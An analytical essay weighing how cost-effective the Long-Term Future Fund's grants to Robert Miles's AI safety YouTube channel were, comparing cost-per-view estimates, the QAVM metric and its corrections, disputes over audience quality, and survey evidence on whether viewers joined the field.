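| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere gave Miles the top grade. He published only one other evaluation, of a community centre in Moscow, which he judged to be as successful as expected.

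The method favored Miles because YouTube view counts are public, whereas a researcher's work might be in an unpublished document. When Sempere followed up on some grantees who had left little trace online, he found that several had produced something. Miles's grade therefore doesn't show that he did better than the six people in the bottom row.

The top grade also depends on what Sempere expected, which he didn't spell out. A fivefold rise in views would beat most people's expectations for a YouTube channel, but Sempere thought the grants' success probably depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society. He called that uncertain and hard to measure, so the grade mainly reflects audience growth.

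He found more generally that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better than the rest. Miles had been making videos for years before the fund paid him, so a grant to him was less risky than most of the others in the round.

### What a view cost

Nine videos at 107,000 views each comes to 963,000 views. Sempere assumed one grant a year and got 7 cents a view. Two grants of $39,000 each would make it about 8 cents. The fund had awarded $99,000 by then, counting the $60,000 from September 2020, which makes it just over 10 cents a view.

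Even that is approximate, because the 2020 grant also paid for helping other organisations with media, and some of it may have gone into videos released after Sempere's count. People have also kept watching the nine videos since 2021, so the cost per view has fallen.

Miles also had other income. Sempere put his Patreon income at about $12,000 a year and supposed that he earned something from advertising. Advertising probably brought in little. Drew Spartz, who runs the AI safety channel AI Species, has reported earning $4 to $7 per 1,000 views. At those rates, Miles's nine videos would have earned roughly $4,000 to $7,000 over two years if he ran ads on all of them. Adding that and two years of Patreon income ($24,000) to the grants gives a total of about 13 cents a view, of which the fund supplied more than three quarters.

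Sempere thought the fund should share the credit for the views with these other sources. He mentioned the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among people who achieve something together. Each contributor's share is the average of what they add on joining, across every order in which the contributors could have joined. Suppose the videos wouldn't exist if any one of Miles, the fund or his patrons dropped out. Each then gets a third of the credit, and the fund has paid $99,000 for the equivalent of 321,000 views, or 31 cents each. Sempere suggested something like 30 cents, without showing his working, and still thought it "pretty cheap".

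The income figures also help answer whether Miles needed the money, a question Habryka's write-ups left open. It would be hard to make videos full-time on $12,000 a year and a little advertising income. But Miles has said he funded his early work himself and began asking for grants only in about 2018. He would probably have made some videos without the LTFF, but fewer, or with less time for each.

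### Minutes per dollar

A view can last ten seconds or half an hour, so views are a crude measure of reach. In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch proposed a better one in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* He recommends grants through the crowdfunding site Manifund and worked on the estimate with Manifund's Austin Chen. They wanted to publish estimates of how much good a donation to AI safety does, as GiveWell does for global health, so that donors could compare charities and dispute the numbers.

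Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, or QAVM:

*QAVM = views × video length × share of the video watched × Qa × Qf × Qm*

The first three terms give the minutes people spent watching. Qa is the quality of the audience, where 1 is a person chosen at random from the world, and viewers count for more if they have more influence or are about to choose a career. Qf is fidelity, or how well the video conveys an important message. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear. Someone who most wants viewers to take jobs in AI safety might give 0.5 to a video that argues for pausing AI, and −1 to one that argues for building it as fast as possible.

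Abramovitch wrote a script to collect the views and length of every video on Miles's channel. He assumed that people watched 33% of each video on average, and got 31.6 million viewer-minutes. The LTFF had given Miles about $300,000 over three years, so Abramovitch took $100,000 as a typical year's cost and multiplied it by ten years of making videos, for a total of $1 million. That works out to about 32 viewer-minutes per dollar.

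Miles's Qf was 1 because Abramovitch used the average Miles video as the standard. His Qa and overall multiplier were both 12, which implies a Qm of 1. With that multiplier, his videos produced about 380 QAVM per dollar, above the 150 to 300 that Abramovitch considered typical of a good AI safety channel.

He compared this with what a dollar might buy elsewhere. Paying people the average world wage to watch would buy 10 minutes of viewing. Promoting an existing video on YouTube would buy about 8 minutes. A Super Bowl advertisement would also buy about 8, or 24 after adjusting for its mostly American audience. Miles's figure of 32 minutes includes the cost of making the videos. The other figures leave out production costs, so his looks good even before the adjustment for quality.

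### Miles's corrections

Abramovitch hadn't managed to reach Miles before publishing the estimate. Miles later replied that his funding couldn't have come to $1 million, and that an AI research tool had put the total at about $300,000. His own statistics showed 46.4 million minutes of watch time on the channel, almost 50% more than the estimate. If the script counted views and video lengths correctly, people were watching nearly half of each video rather than a third.

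| Assumptions | Viewer-minutes | Cost | Minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch's original estimate | 31.6 million | $1 million | 32 |
| Miles's watch time, same cost | 46.4 million | $1 million | 46 |
| Miles's watch time, grants only | 46.4 million | $300,000 | 155 |
| The same with Computerphile added | 143.7 million | $300,000 | 479 |

Miles concluded that the original figure understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8. The lower number leaves out his earliest Computerphile videos, which he didn't think his funding had caused.

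The correction to the watch time is clearly right because it replaces a guess with data. The cost is harder to settle. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid time. Abramovitch had applied the same rule to other creators, arguing that they could otherwise look efficient by not paying themselves, and that they won't work unpaid forever. The rule is reasonable for comparing channels. A donor who wants to know what the grants bought might prefer the $300,000 figure, but then shouldn't count viewing that came from work Miles did before the grants, and the 46.4 million minutes include videos from before 2019.

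The figure of 479 minutes per dollar is best treated as an upper limit, because it includes viewing minutes from Computerphile but counts only Miles's grants as costs. Computerphile has its own audience and production costs, and would have had other guests if Miles hadn't appeared. Some of those minutes still belong in the total, because the fund was supporting Miles's work as a communicator in general.

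All of these figures are also averages over the channel's whole life, as Abramovitch acknowledged. A funder deciding on another grant needs to know how much extra viewing it would produce, which could be much more or much less than these averages imply.

### Is his audience really that good?

Most of the argument about the estimate was about the audience score of 12. Rational Animations, a team that makes animated videos on AI safety and related subjects, scored 4. If Miles had also scored 4, his original result would have been about 126 QAVM per dollar, below the range for a good channel.

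Abramovitch based the score partly on an informal poll. He asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked best, and all of them named Miles first. Three told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. Abramovitch found the result striking because Miles's view counts were not especially high.

Michael Trazzi, who makes AI safety podcasts and short videos, thought this gave Miles too much credit. Miles was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and for years almost the only one, and he appears on camera, which makes him easier to remember than an animation team. People who joined the field during those years would therefore name him, even if newer channels now attract equally promising viewers. Trazzi also thought Abramovitch had the inference backwards, because even if everyone in a promising group knows Miles, most people who watch him may not be promising.

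Trazzi had a stake, since his own channels had scored badly, but both points are good, and the poll's sample strengthens them. Abramovitch had run into about 46 of the 50 respondents at Mox, a San Francisco venue, or at a regular social event called Taco Tuesday. He messaged the other four, who worked in AI safety. He accepted that this biased the answers toward San Francisco and the AI safety community.

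Abramovitch's better argument was that many viewers found Miles through Computerphile, whose audience is largely young people who enjoy technical puzzles in their spare time. Trading firms pay heavily to advertise on mathematics channels with similar audiences, presumably because a few of the viewers are very valuable to them. He also pointed out that average income in the United States is about seven times the world average, so an ordinary American viewer would score 7 on income alone. A score of 12 for a technical audience isn't outlandish on that scale. But Rational Animations' viewers also tend to have computers and free time, and it isn't obvious why they should count for only a third as much.

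Abramovitch added that the score wasn't the main reason Rational Animations did poorly. The channel had spent almost $4.4 million, more than all the other channels put together, and it came eighth with or without the adjustments for quality.

### Are minutes the right thing to count?

Several readers objected to measuring success in minutes watched, which they said matter only if they lead to something, such as a change of career or a letter to a politician. One compared it to counting the bed nets a charity hands out rather than the cases of malaria it prevents. Abramovitch agreed that he really wanted to pay for such results, but defended viewing time as a rough proxy for engagement. He doubted that many people had ever acted on a video of less than a minute.

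Another reader suspected that the first minute someone spends on a topic is worth far more than the hundredth, and recalculated the results as views per dollar. Miles had about 7, compared with 217 for Trazzi's TikTok clips and 36 for AI in Context, a channel run by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Only Rational Animations and Doom Debates, a debate show, did worse than Miles. But this calculation used the $1 million cost. At $300,000, he would have had about 23 views per dollar, level with the Cognitive Revolution podcast in the middle of the table. His place in any ranking depends heavily on the choice of cost figure and measure of viewing.

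Seven views per dollar is about 14 cents a view. This is close to the cost from Sempere's figures, which covered a different period and were calculated differently. The agreement makes the basic cost fairly believable, but it doesn't show how much a view is worth.

Others have measured more than views. The Existential Risk Observatory, which works mainly with traditional media, surveys people before and after they see an article or video, and reports that about 22% come to regard AI as an existential risk and keep that view. Another YouTuber, Siliconversations, urged viewers to email their political representatives, and about 80,000 views led to some 2,000 emails. Miles aimed to interest future researchers, which is harder to track because the result may come years later, but a survey could still have asked his viewers whether they had applied for a course or a job.

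### Did viewers join the field?

The most suggestive survey evidence comes from early 2021, when AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, asked people interested in AI safety what was holding them back. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* later used the answers to compare people in industry with people in universities. In a comment on that analysis, one of the people who ran the survey estimated from the timing of the responses that half of the respondents came from Miles's audience.

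One question had 120 answers from people in industry and academia, so half of the respondents would be a substantial number of people. They were evidently more than casual viewers, since they had filled in a form about what they needed in order to work on AI safety. This suggests that many people in Miles's audience responded when they heard about the survey.

But the survey wasn't a random sample of newcomers, and its organisers had spread it as widely as they could. A channel with a large following will supply many of the responses to any survey its viewers hear about. The questions were about obstacles, not how people had first heard of the field or whether they later found work in it. The estimate can't confirm Habryka's guess that the channel might account for more than 15% of newcomers, though it makes the guess more plausible.

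The same analysis also includes evidence that much of the intended audience had not yet been reached. The researcher Vael Gates interviewed close to 100 AI researchers and found that only 39% had heard of AI alignment, although Miles had been explaining it on YouTube for years by then. His viewers may have been mostly students and programmers rather than established researchers, which would fit the aim he described to the fund.

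If the three people Abramovitch met were the only ones the videos recruited, and none would have joined the field otherwise, the fund would have paid about $100,000 for each, excluding the fellowship money. There are almost certainly more, because Abramovitch found three just by asking around for a few days in one city. But some of them might have found the field anyway, through a book or a friend. Abramovitch wrote that a few people owed their careers at least partly to the videos, so other things may have influenced them too.

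### Was this one of the fund's clearer successes?

The fund's managers don't seem to have published a ranking of their grants. The nearest thing is the list of "outstanding outcomes" on the fund's web page, which very probably includes one of Miles's stipends. The April 2023 report highlighted three grants, none of them to Miles. This is weak evidence against his grants, since the managers were choosing from more than 300 and most of his videos came from outside the period the report covered.

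A 2024 argument on the EA Forum gives a better sense of Miles's reputation. A critic had found that the fund gave Lone Pine Games $100,000 in July 2022 for a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, there was no sign of the game. The critic asked what it could have added, since Miles had already explained the problem clearly in two videos.

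Those videos date from 2017, two years before the LTFF first paid him. They are good evidence that Miles could do the job, which supports the decision to fund him, but they are not results of the grants.

Habryka, who had evaluated the game, said that the grant looked bad in retrospect and that he probably wouldn't make it again. He still defended the hits-based approach behind it. Miles's grants are an obvious candidate for a hit.

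Commenters then discussed whether games could work at all. One said that a well-known game about an AI making paperclips had attracted 450,000 players in 11 days, yet they knew of nobody who had gone to work on AI safety because of it. Another compared this with a two-year-old introductory video by Miles that had only 150,000 views. The reply was that some people did trace their decision to work in the field to Miles. Habryka, however, knew several people who had discovered AI safety ideas through the paperclip game. Two well-connected people thus had different impressions of the game's influence, which is a reason to be careful with anecdotes about Miles's influence too.

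In this discussion, someone speaking for the fund, apparently Caleb Parikh, listed Miles's videos among the work worth evaluating. He added that the fund had commissioned some evaluations and been unhappy with the results. His list also covered technical research, governance and biosecurity, which made up nearly everything the fund paid for, so he wasn't expressing particular doubt about Miles. But five years after the first grant, the fund still had no public evaluation of the videos.
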